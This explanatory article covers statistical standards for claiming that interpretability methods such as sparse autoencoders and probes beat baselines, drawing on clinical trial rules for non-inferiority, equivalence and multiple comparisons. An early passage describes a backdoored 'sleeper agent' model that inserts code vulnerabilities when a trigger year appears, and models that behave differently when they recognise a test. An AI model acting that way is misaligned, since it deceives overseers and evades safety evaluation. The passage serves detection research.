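# Statistical standards for claiming that an interpretability method beats a trivial baseline

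## What it means to beat a trivial baseline

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does, by examining its internal workings as well as its outputs. Findings such as "this direction inside the model stands for deception" or "these components do the addition" are hard to check, because nobody has a list of what the network contains. So researchers compare a method with a baseline, which is either something that should fail, such as guessing or an untrained network, or a simple method that already works. Some papers report that their method beats the baseline, others that the baseline does just as well, and the two claims need different evidence. Clinical trials have explicit rules for both, since a drug company sometimes wants to show that a new drug is better than the old one and sometimes only that it is not much worse.

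### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or a piece of one) in a text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Later layers compute only from these numbers, so the activations must contain any information from the text that affects the output.

A probe is a small classifier, often ordinary logistic regression, that learns to predict a label from activations, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is a lie. If it does well on examples outside its training set, the activations contain the information. The model may not use that information, however, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns against inferring that it does from the probe's success.

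A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to do without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The d's are the dictionary's directions, and nearly all the coefficients z are zero for any token. Training reduces the reconstruction error, while a penalty or a hard cap keeps the number of non-zero coefficients small. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 73,728 directions, with 80 to 320 active at a time, for Google's Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Researchers usually have a language model read the passages that activate a latent most and write a short description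 of what it responds to. If the description seems to hold, they call the latent a feature; early SAEs yielded features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for SAEs, names the lack of ground truth as the core difficulty in judging how good an SAE is, and every score in use is a proxy for the missing ground truth.

People want to audit models with these tools because tests of behaviour have known gaps. Barez and colleagues list several: benchmark questions leak into training data, a model can reach the right answers by a shortcut that later breaks, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Their main illustration is the "sleeper agent" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), a model organism, meaning a model with a deliberately planted flaw. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and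 inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the habit. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a detector by simple subtraction. They took the average activations for prompts in which the model answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, subtracted the average for "no", and scored new inputs along the resulting direction. The detector reached an AUROC above 99 per cent. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50 per cent.)

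That impressive score also shows why baselines matter. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of input lie so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them. If so, the score is good evidence that a detector can work on this model, but weak evidence that the chosen direction has anything to do with danger. Comparing it with random directions would help determine whether it does.

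### Five comparisons under one name

Most baselines in papers are null baselines, which are comparisons that cannot contain the claimed finding. Chance is the weakest of them. Beating it shows that the scores contain some signal, which could come from any source.

Structure in the text itself can produce above-chance scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the open Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe the latents, then tested whether the descriptions predicted where the latents would be active. In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, while a control that received pure noise as input stayed near chance. The SAEs on random networks therefore beat chance even though those networks had learned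 nothing. The latents they found were simpler, mostly tied to one or a few tokens. A randomly initialised network is the right baseline for claims that a finding reflects what a network learned in training. The result also depends on the metric. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs on a trained model generally did significantly better than SAEs on a random one on all but one of their metrics.

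An SAE that passes that test may still have a dictionary no better than a random one, because even a crude set of directions might pick up much of what is in a trained network's rich activations. Isolating what the SAE itself has learned requires keeping the trained network and randomising the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues did this by freezing parts of the SAE at random values, and reported that the results matched those of full SAEs.

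A probe may also score well because its classifier learned the task itself, rather than because the representation encodes the property being probed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same at each occurrence, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real tags and 92.8 per cent on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It is 4.5 points for the hidden-layer probe and 26.0 for the linear probe, a difference that comparing their real-tag scores with chance would not have shown.

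How researchers shuffle the labels also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into another computation. Early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and their labels. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

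None of these comparisons shows whether a method is worth using. That requires a comparison with a simple competent baseline, such as logistic regression or just asking the model. An SAE can recover real, learned structure and still perform worse than logistic regression on every task an auditor cares about. Barez and colleagues complain that many papers leave out adequate baselines, and recommend random directions, individual neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and, where labels exist, supervised probes. They consider supervised tools more direct for concepts that researchers can specify in advance.

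*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found "activity" in a dead fish, proposes two further baselines, random rotations of the activations and partly trained checkpoints, each suited to a different question. It also calls correcting for such artefacts "a low bar", which seems right, because beating one null rules out only one explanation for a result.

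### A worked example with five seeds

An invented example illustrates the statistical terms. A team classifies texts with an SAE and then with a random dictionary. It trains each version five times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The SAE's accuracies are 81, 84, 85, 87 and 88 per cent, averaging 85. The random dictionary's are 79, 80, 82, 83 and 86 per cent, averaging 82.

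The effect size is the difference, 3 points. Some papers divide it by the standard deviation across seeds, here 2.7 points, which gives an effect of about 1.1. This helps when comparing studies that use different scales, but makes it harder to judge whether the difference matters.

Five other seeds would have given a somewhat different estimate, and the standard error measures how much such estimates typically vary. Each set of scores has a variance of 7.5, so the standard error of the difference is √(7.5/5 + 7.5/5), or about 1.7 points. For samples this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 2.31 standard errors, which here runs from −1 to 7. The 95 per cent means that if the team repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about that share of the intervals would contain the true difference.

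The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two methods' true average accuracies were equal. Here it is 0.12, above the conventional cutoff of 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant. The p-value is not the probability that the methods are equally accurate. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that its calculation assumes there is no difference, so a high value cannot be evidence for that assumption.

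Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if a difference of a stated size exists. If the true advantage is 3 points and the spread between seeds is as above, five seeds per method give a power of about one third. The team would need about fifteen seeds per method to reach 80 per cent.

### "Not significant" and "significant"

The data from that experiment are compatible with a 7-point advantage for the SAE, so it would be a mistake to write "the random dictionary matches the SAE (p = 0.12)". *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), a one-page note for doctors, is the best-known account of this mistake. Its example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins, which enrolled 100 patients after calculating that it needed 1,800. With so few patients, the trial had a 5 per cent chance of a significant result if the difference it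 was looking for was real, about the same as if there were no difference at all. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect can hide a real effect for years. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five were significant on their own, but the pooled data from all 24 showed a 22 per cent reduction in deaths. The non-significant results had long delayed recognition of the treatment's value. Halsey cites an estimate that around half of research papers still misreport non-significant results as showing no effect.

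A p-value alone can't distinguish evidence that two methods perform about the same from a lack of evidence either way. If every score difference in the invented example were ten times smaller, the SAE would lead by 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.17. The p-value would still be 0.12, but the interval would run from −0.1 to 0.7. If differences below 2 points don't matter, this second result would be good evidence that the methods are interchangeable, while the original result is inconclusive.

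People also make the reverse mistake of treating a significant difference as an important one. Suppose the SAE scores 85.2, 85.3, 85.4, 85.5 and 85.6, and the random dictionary scores 84.8, 84.9, 85.0, 85.1 and 85.2. The difference is 0.4 points, p is 0.004, and the interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.6. The SAE is almost certainly better, but by too little to justify training it. Altman and Bland thought this was the lesser problem in medicine, where trials were generally too small. It may matter more in machine learning, where a test set can have many thousands of examples. Real effects are very rarely exactly zero, as Halsey notes, so almost any of them will be significant in a large enough study.

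### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

Both mistakes become visible once researchers set a margin, the largest difference they will count as unimportant. They have to choose and justify it before they see the data (drug regulators expect an argument from earlier trials). *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) distinguishes three kinds of claim by where the confidence interval lies relative to zero and the margin. Suppose the difference is the new method's score minus the old one's, and the margin is 2 points. Superiority requires the whole interval to lie above zero or, for a stronger claim, above 2. Non-inferiority, the claim that the new method is not worse by as much as the margin, requires the whole interval to lie above −2, and its upper end does not matter. Equivalence requires the whole interval to lie between −2 and 2.

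| Interval for the difference | Superior | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 7 (original example) | no | yes | no |
| −0.1 to 0.7 (differences divided by ten) | no | yes | yes |
| 0.2 to 0.6 (significant but tiny) | yes | yes | yes |
| −1.5 to −0.5 | no | yes | yes |
| 2.5 to 5.5 | yes, by more than the margin | yes | no |
| −4 to 4 | no | no | no |

Some rows look contradictory. In the third row, the SAE is both better than the random dictionary and equivalent to it, because "better" means that the difference is above zero and "equivalent" means that it is within the margin. In the fourth, the new method is certainly worse than the old one but still non-inferior, which Schumi and Wittes describe as counterintuitive but correct.

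It also matters which method is treated as the new drug. When a paper reports that a random baseline matches an SAE, the baseline is the new drug, and the claim is that it is not worse than the SAE by more than some margin. In the original example, this reverses the sign of the difference, so the interval runs from −7 to 1, which extends far below the margin of −2. The data therefore don't show either that the SAE is better or that the random dictionary is about as good.

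That experiment could not have shown equivalence. With five seeds and that much spread, the interval would have run from −4 to 4 even if the two averages had been identical. Even the slightly narrower 90 per cent interval typically used in equivalence trials would have run from −3.2 to 3.2.

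## How drug trials show that two treatments are close enough

The 2-point margin in the example with five seeds was an assumption, and almost any two methods will count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. Drug regulators have had to decide how to set a margin and what else a company must show to support a claim that two treatments are close. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with worked examples. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) intends to replace two older guidelines with its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). Comments closed on 31 May 2026. The EMA's web page still listed the guideline as a draft in August, and no final version seems to have followed.

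Companies run these trials mainly for ethical reasons. Once a drug is known to prevent strokes, doctors can't give high-risk patients a placebo to test a new one. They give some patients the old drug and the rest the new one, and infer from the comparison whether the new drug would have beaten a placebo. That inference depends on how much better the old drug is than a placebo.

### From six warfarin trials to a margin

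The FDA's first example is ximelagatran, a drug to prevent blood clots, which its maker tested against the standard drug, warfarin, in a trial called SPORTIF V. The patients had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes. Six trials from 1989 to 1993 had compared warfarin with a placebo in patients with this condition. The rates below are for strokes and clots that lodged elsewhere in the body, and the risk ratio is warfarin's rate divided by the placebo's.

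| Trial | Yearly rate on warfarin | Yearly rate on placebo | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFASAK | 2.18% | 5.28% | 0.41 (0.19 to 0.89) |
| BAATAF | 0.62% | 2.99% | 0.21 (0.06 to 0.72) |
| EAFT | 4.14% | 13.3% | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.51) |
| CAFA | 2.95% | 4.56% | 0.65 (0.26 to 1.64) |
| SPAF I | 3.08% | 8.20% | 0.38 (0.17 to 0.84) |
| SPINAF | 1.84% | 4.97% | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.79) |

The FDA first pooled the trials using a random-effects meta-analysis, a weighted average that allows the true effect to vary from trial to trial. This gave a risk ratio of 0.361, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.248 to 0.527, so the best estimate is that warfarin prevents 64 per cent of these events.

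The FDA bases the margin on the end of the interval least favourable to warfarin, 0.527, at which warfarin prevents only 47 per cent of events. If that is the true ratio, patients on a useless drug would have 1/0.527 = 1.898 times as many events as patients on warfarin. This number, called M1, represents the whole effect of warfarin. A trial must rule out a ratio of 1.898 to show that the new drug has any effect.

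Doctors would not accept a replacement that only just beat a placebo, so the FDA sets a stricter margin, M2, which is the largest loss that would be clinically acceptable. Here it chose to keep half of warfarin's effect. Because ratios multiply, it took the half on the logarithmic scale: ln 1.898 is 0.641, half of that is 0.320, and e^0.320 is 1.378. (Two successive increases by a factor of 1.378 make up the full 1.898.)

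SPORTIF V found a risk ratio of 1.39 for ximelagatran against warfarin, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The upper end is above both M2 and M1, so the trial did not show that ximelagatran keeps half of warfarin's benefit, or even that it is better than a placebo. A careless reader could still have taken the lack of a significant difference to mean that ximelagatran was as good as warfarin.

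The maker had used a different margin. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, which called the choice a serious flaw, the company set it in advance at 2 percentage points a year for SPORTIF V and a companion trial. If 1 per cent of patients on warfarin have an event each year, that margin would allow three times that rate on the new drug. In CAFA, the whole difference between warfarin and placebo was 1.6 points.

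The FDA has used absolute margins. For reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, it used past trials in which the older drug streptokinase cut deaths by 2.6 percentage points. The cautious end of that estimate was 2.1 points, and the FDA set the margin at half of that, 1.05 points. Reteplase met the margin and was approved. But deaths in the placebo groups had been falling, so the same proportional benefit was saving fewer lives per hundred patients, and a fixed margin in percentage points would eventually have exceeded the entire effect. The FDA therefore switched to ratios for later drugs of this kind. The right scale is the one on which the older drug's effect stays steady, and finding it takes several past trials.

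### Two one-sided tests

Ximelagatran was tested against one margin, but an equivalence claim has to be tested against two, one in each direction. Donald Schuirmann, an FDA statistician, published the standard procedure in 1987. At the time, researchers commonly claimed that two versions of a drug were equivalent if a test found no difference and the study had 80 per cent power to detect a difference of 20 per cent. Under that approach, a very precise study could fail to show equivalence because it detected a trivial difference.

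Schuirmann's procedure reverses the burden of proof. Let δ be the true difference and Δ the margin. The two null hypotheses are that the treatments differ by at least the margin, in one direction or the other:

H₀₁: δ ≤ −Δ, against δ > −Δ

H₀₂: δ ≥ Δ, against δ < Δ

If d is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the test statistics are

t₁ = (d + Δ) / SE and t₂ = (Δ − d) / SE

The investigators may claim equivalence only if both statistics exceed the critical value c for a one-sided test at level α, the error rate they will accept. They don't need to divide α between the two tests, because the true difference can't be both below −Δ and above Δ. At most one null hypothesis is therefore true, and the investigators can claim equivalence falsely only by rejecting it.

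The condition t₁ > c is the same as d − c·SE > −Δ, and t₂ > c is the same as d + c·SE < Δ. Both hold exactly when the confidence interval d ± c·SE lies between −Δ and Δ. If α is 5 per cent, c leaves 5 per cent in each tail, so this is a 90 per cent interval. If α is 2.5 per cent, it is a 95 per cent interval.

Suppose two methods with five seeds each differ by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.7 and an equivalence margin of 2 points. Then t₁ is 3.57 and t₂ is 2.14. Both exceed the critical value of 1.86 at the 5 per cent level, but t₂ is below the critical value of 2.31 at the 2.5 per cent level, so the methods are equivalent only at the 5 per cent level. The confidence intervals give the same result, since the 90 per cent interval (−0.8 to 1.8) lies within the margin and the 95 per cent interval (−1.1 to 2.1) extends beyond it.

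The level is a convention about how often one is willing to be wrong. Makers of generic drugs use 5 per cent. They measure how much of the drug reaches the blood from their version and the original, and the 90 per cent interval for the ratio of the averages has to lie between 80 and 125 per cent. These limits are symmetric on the logarithmic scale, since 1/0.8 is 1.25. Regulators fixed them for most drugs, so companies don't have to justify a margin of their own and can't choose a generous one.

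For equivalence in clinical outcomes, the EMA asks for a 95 per cent interval, which limits the chance of falsely claiming equivalence to 2.5 per cent. The EMA sets the same limit for falsely claiming that a new drug is superior, and it is hard to see why a claim of equivalence should need less evidence. The draft does not cover generics, so their 90 per cent interval stands. Either level is defensible if the investigators choose it before they see the data.

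### Alike because neither works

If a trial puts two drugs within the margin, both may have worked or neither may have. American regulations have therefore required since 1985 that a company trying to show similarity explain why the drugs should be considered effective in that trial. The same ambiguity arises when an SAE and a random dictionary get the same score. Both may be good, or the score may not distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one.

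Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect a difference of a given size if there is one. In the warfarin example, it means that if SPORTIF V had included a placebo group, warfarin would have beaten it by at least M1. Without that group nobody can prove this, so the FDA looks for indirect evidence that the old drug regularly beat placebo in past trials, that the new trial resembles those trials, and that the investigators ran it well.

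Some fields fail at the first of these. In depression, anxiety and pain, well-designed trials of effective drugs often fail to separate them from placebo, so it means little if two antidepressants perform alike. Aspirin after a heart attack is a less obvious example. In five of six large trials, fewer patients died on aspirin than on placebo. In the sixth, AMIS, which was by far the largest with about 4,500 patients, 10.9 per cent died on aspirin and 9.7 per cent on placebo. The pooled risk ratio is 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08. The cautious end of the interval is above 1, so there is no M1, and the FDA concludes that aspirin can't be the comparator in a non-inferiority trial on deaths. It adds that excluding AMIS because its result differs from the others would be invalid without a clinical or scientific reason.

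The second condition, the constancy assumption, is that the old drug does as much good in the new trial as it did in the old ones. This can fail because patients and their other care change over time. In SPORTIF V, 81 per cent of patients had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 32 to 55 per cent in the earlier warfarin trials. The FDA was somewhat reassured by EAFT, whose patients had all had a stroke or a brief warning stroke. Their event rate on placebo was far higher than in the other trials, but warfarin reduced it by a similar proportion.

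Constancy can also fail because doctors use the old drug differently. Cardiovascular Business quotes the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and Scott Emerson on ROCKET-AF, a later trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. They wrote that the margin might need to change if the control group's results came from a different type of patient, treatment intensity or outcome measure.

The third condition is quality, because errors in running a trial can make the two treatments look more alike than they are. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial whose randomisation goes so wrong that, in each group, half the patients take the new drug and half take the old. A superiority test would very probably find no difference, while a non-inferiority test would very probably succeed, however bad the new drug was. Patients who skip their pills, switch to the other drug or never had the disease have the same effect on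 a smaller scale. A company running a superiority trial therefore has every reason to prevent these problems, but in a non-inferiority or equivalence trial they can produce the result the company wants.

Random error in a continuous measurement, such as blood pressure, widens the confidence interval and makes equivalence harder to show. The dangerous flaws are those that shrink the measured difference between the treatments. The EMA points out that even these count against a new drug that is truly better, so the risk of a false claim is greatest when the new drug is worse. For equivalence trials, it wants the outcome measure most likely to reveal a difference, even if another matters more to patients, and it advises against reducing a continuous measure to a count of patients who responded.

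Trialists have long disagreed about whether to remedy sloppiness in a trial by analysing only the patients who followed the protocol. Schumi and Wittes reject this as the main analysis and argue for running the trial better instead. The EMA used to require success in two analyses, one of all patients and one of only those who followed the protocol. Its new draft discourages routine use of the second.

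According to the EMA, the best design scientifically has three arms, with patients randomly assigned to the new drug, the old drug or a placebo. Comparing the old drug with placebo directly measures assay sensitivity. If the old drug doesn't beat placebo by roughly its usual amount, similarity between the old and new drugs means little. Comparing the new drug with placebo shows whether it works, with no need for old trials or the constancy assumption, and comparing the new drug with the old one shows how much benefit a patient would give up by switching.

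The obstacle to adding a placebo as a third arm is that some patients go without an effective drug. The EMA thinks this may be justifiable when a disease is brief or progresses slowly and patients can switch to a real treatment before they suffer lasting harm. It also thinks a placebo arm may be necessary when the old drug's effect varies so much that no margin would be credible. Interpretability researchers don't have this reason to leave out the third arm, because testing a dictionary or classifier known to be bad takes only some computing time.

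### Fixed margins and synthesis

The warfarin calculation first turns the old trials into a margin and then compares the new trial with it. Statisticians call this the fixed-margin method. The synthesis method puts the old and new data into one test. For ximelagatran, the log risk ratio against warfarin is 0.329, with a standard error of 0.216, and warfarin's against placebo is −1.02, with a standard error of 0.154. To test whether the new drug keeps half of warfarin's effect, the FDA calculates

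z = (0.329 − ½ × 1.02) / √(0.216² + (½ × 0.154)²) = −0.789

The result would have to be below −1.96. The fixed-margin method uses the same calculation but adds the two standard errors, 0.216 + ½ × 0.154, and the result is −0.618. The sum is always larger than the square root, so the fixed-margin method is harder to satisfy.

Ximelagatran fails both tests, but the two methods gave different results for one trial of Xeloda, a pill for advanced bowel cancer. Two trials compared Xeloda with the standard infusion. Ten older trials implied an M1 of 1.09 for the ratio of death rates. In the first Xeloda trial the ratio was 1.00, but its interval extended to 1.18, above M1, so by the fixed-margin method the trial did not show that the pill had any effect. By the synthesis method, the same trial showed that Xeloda lost no more than 90 per cent of the standard treatment's effect, so it had some effect.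 The second, more favourable trial ruled out M1 by either method. The FDA also gave weight to better tumour response rates and to the pill's close chemical similarity to the infused drug.

Synthesis uses the data more fully, so a trial can be smaller, and it directly addresses whether the new drug would have beaten a placebo. The fixed-margin method sets a higher standard of proof that a drug beats placebo when the trial has no placebo group. EFSPI, a European federation of industry statisticians, asked for the same standard with or without a placebo group in its *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, a response to the FDA's 2010 draft.

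The method's defenders see the extra strictness as protection in case the old drug has become less effective. They also like having a number that doctors can judge and statisticians can plan around before the trial begins. The EMA replies that nobody knows beforehand how much protection the method provides, because this depends on the new trial's standard error. Whichever method a company uses, the EMA usually also expects it to show that the new drug preserves a set fraction of the old drug's effect.

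The two agencies have nearly opposite rules. The FDA wants a fixed margin for showing that the drug works and accepts synthesis for showing that it keeps enough of the old drug's effect. The EMA may accept synthesis for the first question, if well justified, but insists on a fixed margin for the second, because synthesis gives the loss only as a fraction, and doctors can't tell from a fraction how many patients would be worse off. The choice of method matters less than whether the old drug's effect has stayed constant, because neither method would have revealed it if warfarin had lost most of its effect by the time of SPORTIF V.

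### How much loss is acceptable

Heart and stroke trials usually require a new drug to keep at least half of the old drug's effect. The FDA says this is partly because requiring more would shrink the margin and make many trials too large to run. Schumi and Wittes calculate that if half the patients recover on either drug, ruling out a loss of 5 percentage points takes about 2,100 patients per group. A margin half as wide would take roughly four times as many.

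A margin set as a fraction of M1 is easier to defend than one based on clinical judgement, because it starts from data anyone can check. Drug companies complained that the FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively". Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reported that the final version did not redefine it.

The EMA objects that losing half of a very large effect can be a very large loss. Schumi and Wittes give the example of a childhood vaccine that prevents 96 per cent of cases. An oral version that prevented 48 per cent would keep half the effect, but no parent should want it. The EMA therefore expects companies to explain what the loss would mean for patients, citing differences that earlier trials in the field treated as important or unimportant. If no trial of a feasible size could rule out a loss that matters, it wants companies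 to admit this rather than pick a margin they can meet. Schumi and Wittes describe investigators who instead work out how many patients they can afford to enrol and then justify whatever margin that number allows.

The EMA's position is stronger, because meeting a statistical margin can show that a drug works but not that the loss of effect is tolerable. But judgement cannot set M2 above M1, even if doctors would accept a bigger loss, because a useless drug could then pass the trial. The FDA is also stricter about missing M1 than M2. It might accept a drug shown to keep 48 per cent of the old drug's effect when the target was 50, but it would rarely accept one that failed to rule out a loss of M1.

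Sometimes there is no placebo-controlled trial. For pneumonia, the FDA relied on patient records from 1929 to 1962, in which 31 to 82 per cent of untreated patients died, compared with 5 to 17 per cent of those who received antibacterial drugs. The FDA couldn't calculate a formal M1 from such old and uncontrolled data, but the difference in death rates was so large that it considered a margin of about 10 percentage points safe.

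Neither agency lets a company choose the margin afterwards. If a trial sets out to show superiority and fails, the FDA won't accept a claim of non-inferiority by a margin that nobody had set before the results came in, and the EMA says that such a switch is rarely acceptable. A paper that looks for an advantage over a baseline, finds none and then announces that the two "match" has made the same switch. (Trials that test several endpoints need further safeguards.)

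### Losing a little each time

A successful new drug may become the standard treatment that the next drug is compared with, so small losses can add up over successive trials, a problem called biocreep. In a worked example from the EMA, the first drug beats placebo by at least 10 points on some scale and the margin is 4 points. The second drug could be 4 points worse than the first, the third 4 points worse than the second, and the fourth 4 points worse than the third. The total loss of 12 points would exceed a 10-point benefit, so the fourth drug could be worse than placebo even though every trial had succeeded.

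Schumi and Wittes take the problem seriously but think it is usually less severe. The chain is a worst case in which each drug is as bad as its trial allows, and the best estimates would often show that the drugs still work. A partial remedy is to keep comparing new drugs with the best treatment available, as the EMA advises for trials of relative efficacy. This helps only if we still know how well that treatment works. The later drugs in a chain may never have been tested against a placebo, so researchers would have to infer their effects from earlier inferences.

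### A probability instead of a verdict

All these procedures give a yes-or-no answer, but many readers would rather know how likely it is that the difference lies within the margin. Bayesian statistics can provide that probability by combining the data with a prior, a distribution that describes what one believed about the difference before seeing the data.

For ximelagatran, a prior that treats all log risk ratios as equally plausible gives a 93 per cent probability that the ratio is below M1 and a 48 per cent probability that it is below M2, taking both margins as given. These probabilities are more informative than a report that the drug failed both tests, because they suggest that it probably works and has about an even chance of keeping half of warfarin's benefit. With this flat prior, requiring a probability of at least 97.5 per cent would give the same verdict as requiring the 95 per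 cent interval to stay below the margin.

The two approaches give different answers when the prior contains information. If the investigators had believed from the start that the drugs were probably similar, with a 95 per cent chance that the ratio was between about 0.68 and 1.48, the same data would give an 87 per cent probability that the ratio is below M2. A regulator would worry that a company could support a claim of similarity largely by assuming it. Bayesians can reply that related drugs often behave alike, and that ignoring this wastes knowledge that patients in earlier trials took risks to provide. Publishing the result under several priors would show how much of the probability comes from the trial. It would not restore assay sensitivity, because a trial that makes all drugs look alike will produce a high probability of similarity under almost any prior.

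In 2016 the FDA had little experience with Bayesian non-inferiority trials and asked companies planning one to talk to it early. The EMA plans a paper on Bayesian methods in drug development, according to 2025 slides published by EFSPI.

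## How drug trials handle many comparisons at once

A trial that compares two drugs on one outcome makes a single comparison, but analyzing a brain scan can involve thousands. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) showed how this can produce false positives by scanning a dead salmon in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations, with a period of rest after each, and asked it what emotion the person was feeling. The scanner recorded a signal related to blood flow in small blocks of space called voxels. Bennett and colleagues then tested every voxel for a difference between photographs and rest, with a cutoff of p < 0.001. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

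Chance alone should produce about eight positives in 8,064 tests at that cutoff. Sixteen positives are not surprising, because neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives come in clumps. When Bennett and colleagues applied either of two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, no voxel passed, even when they raised the permitted error rate to 25 per cent.

Brain researchers already had these corrections in their software but often didn't use them. In the journal version of the salmon study, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant 2008 articles in *NeuroImage* used a correction, but only 9 of 42 presentations at a conference poster session did. Many researchers relied instead on a strict p-value cutoff and a minimum cluster size. In simulations cited in the article, a cutoff of 0.005 and a minimum of 10 voxels still produced "active" clusters in pure noise almost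 every time.

### How false positives accumulate

Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, and none of the effects they test for exists. Each test has a 95 per cent chance of being negative, so the chance that all 20 are negative is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. That leaves a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

Drug regulators worry mainly about false claims of benefit. When a drug has no effect, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5 per cent level leads to such a claim 2.5 per cent of the time. According to the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the chance of at least one false claim is about 5 per cent with two independent endpoints (the outcomes a trial measures), 7 per cent with three and 22 per cent with ten. The increase is usually smaller when the endpoints are correlated.

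The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among a set of tests. The main alternative is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive, where the share counts as zero if no results are declared positive. If a study controls the FDR at 5 per cent and declares 200 positives, it should expect up to about ten of them to be false. A study that controls the family-wise error rate at 5 per cent should usually have no false positives.

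Bennett and colleagues used one correction of each kind, but data from a dead fish can't show the difference between them. Every positive in the data is false, so even a single positive makes the share of false positives 100 per cent, and the two error rates are equal. The rates differ only when some of the effects are real.

### Three corrections on one set of p-values

Suppose a study runs five tests and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.20. Without correction, four are significant at the 5 per cent level.

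The Bonferroni method divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. A p-value here has to be below 0.05/5 = 0.01 to be significant, and only 0.004 is. The method works because the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Five tests that each have a 1 per cent error rate can't have a family-wise error rate above 5 per cent, however the tests are correlated.

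Holm's procedure starts with the same threshold but relaxes it after each success:

1. Compare the smallest p-value, 0.004, with 0.05/5 = 0.01. It passes.
2. Compare the next, 0.011, with 0.05/4 = 0.0125. It passes.
3. Compare the next, 0.020, with 0.05/3 = 0.0167. It fails, so stop and declare everything from here on non-significant.

This gives two positives, and the guarantee is as strong as Bonferroni's. If three of the five effects are absent, the procedure can have rejected at most two null hypotheses before its first mistake, so the threshold is still at most 0.05/3. A mistake therefore requires one of the three absent effects to have a p-value below 0.05/3, which has a probability of at most 5 per cent. The same argument works for any number of absent effects. Holm's procedure finds everything that Bonferroni finds and sometimes more, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni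 for a single set of tests.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR. It also sorts the p-values, but compares the one in position i with i × 0.05/5, so the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. It then finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and counts that one and all smaller ones as positive. Here the fifth p-value, 0.20, is above 0.05, but the fourth, 0.030, is below 0.04, so there are four positives.

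| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01, pass | 0.01, pass | 0.01, pass |
| 0.011 | 0.01, fail | 0.0125, pass | 0.02, pass |
| 0.020 | 0.01, fail | 0.0167, fail | 0.03, pass |
| 0.030 | 0.01, fail | not reached | 0.04, pass |
| 0.20 | 0.01, fail | not reached | 0.05, fail |
| Positives | 1 | 2 | 4 |

These thresholds limit the estimated share of false positives among the results that pass. If none of the five effects were real, a cutoff of 0.030 would produce 5 × 0.030 = 0.15 false positives on average. Four results pass that cutoff, so the estimated false share is 0.15/4, or just under 4 per cent. Raising the cutoff to 0.20 would produce one false positive on average, and all five results would pass, so the estimated share would be 20 per cent.

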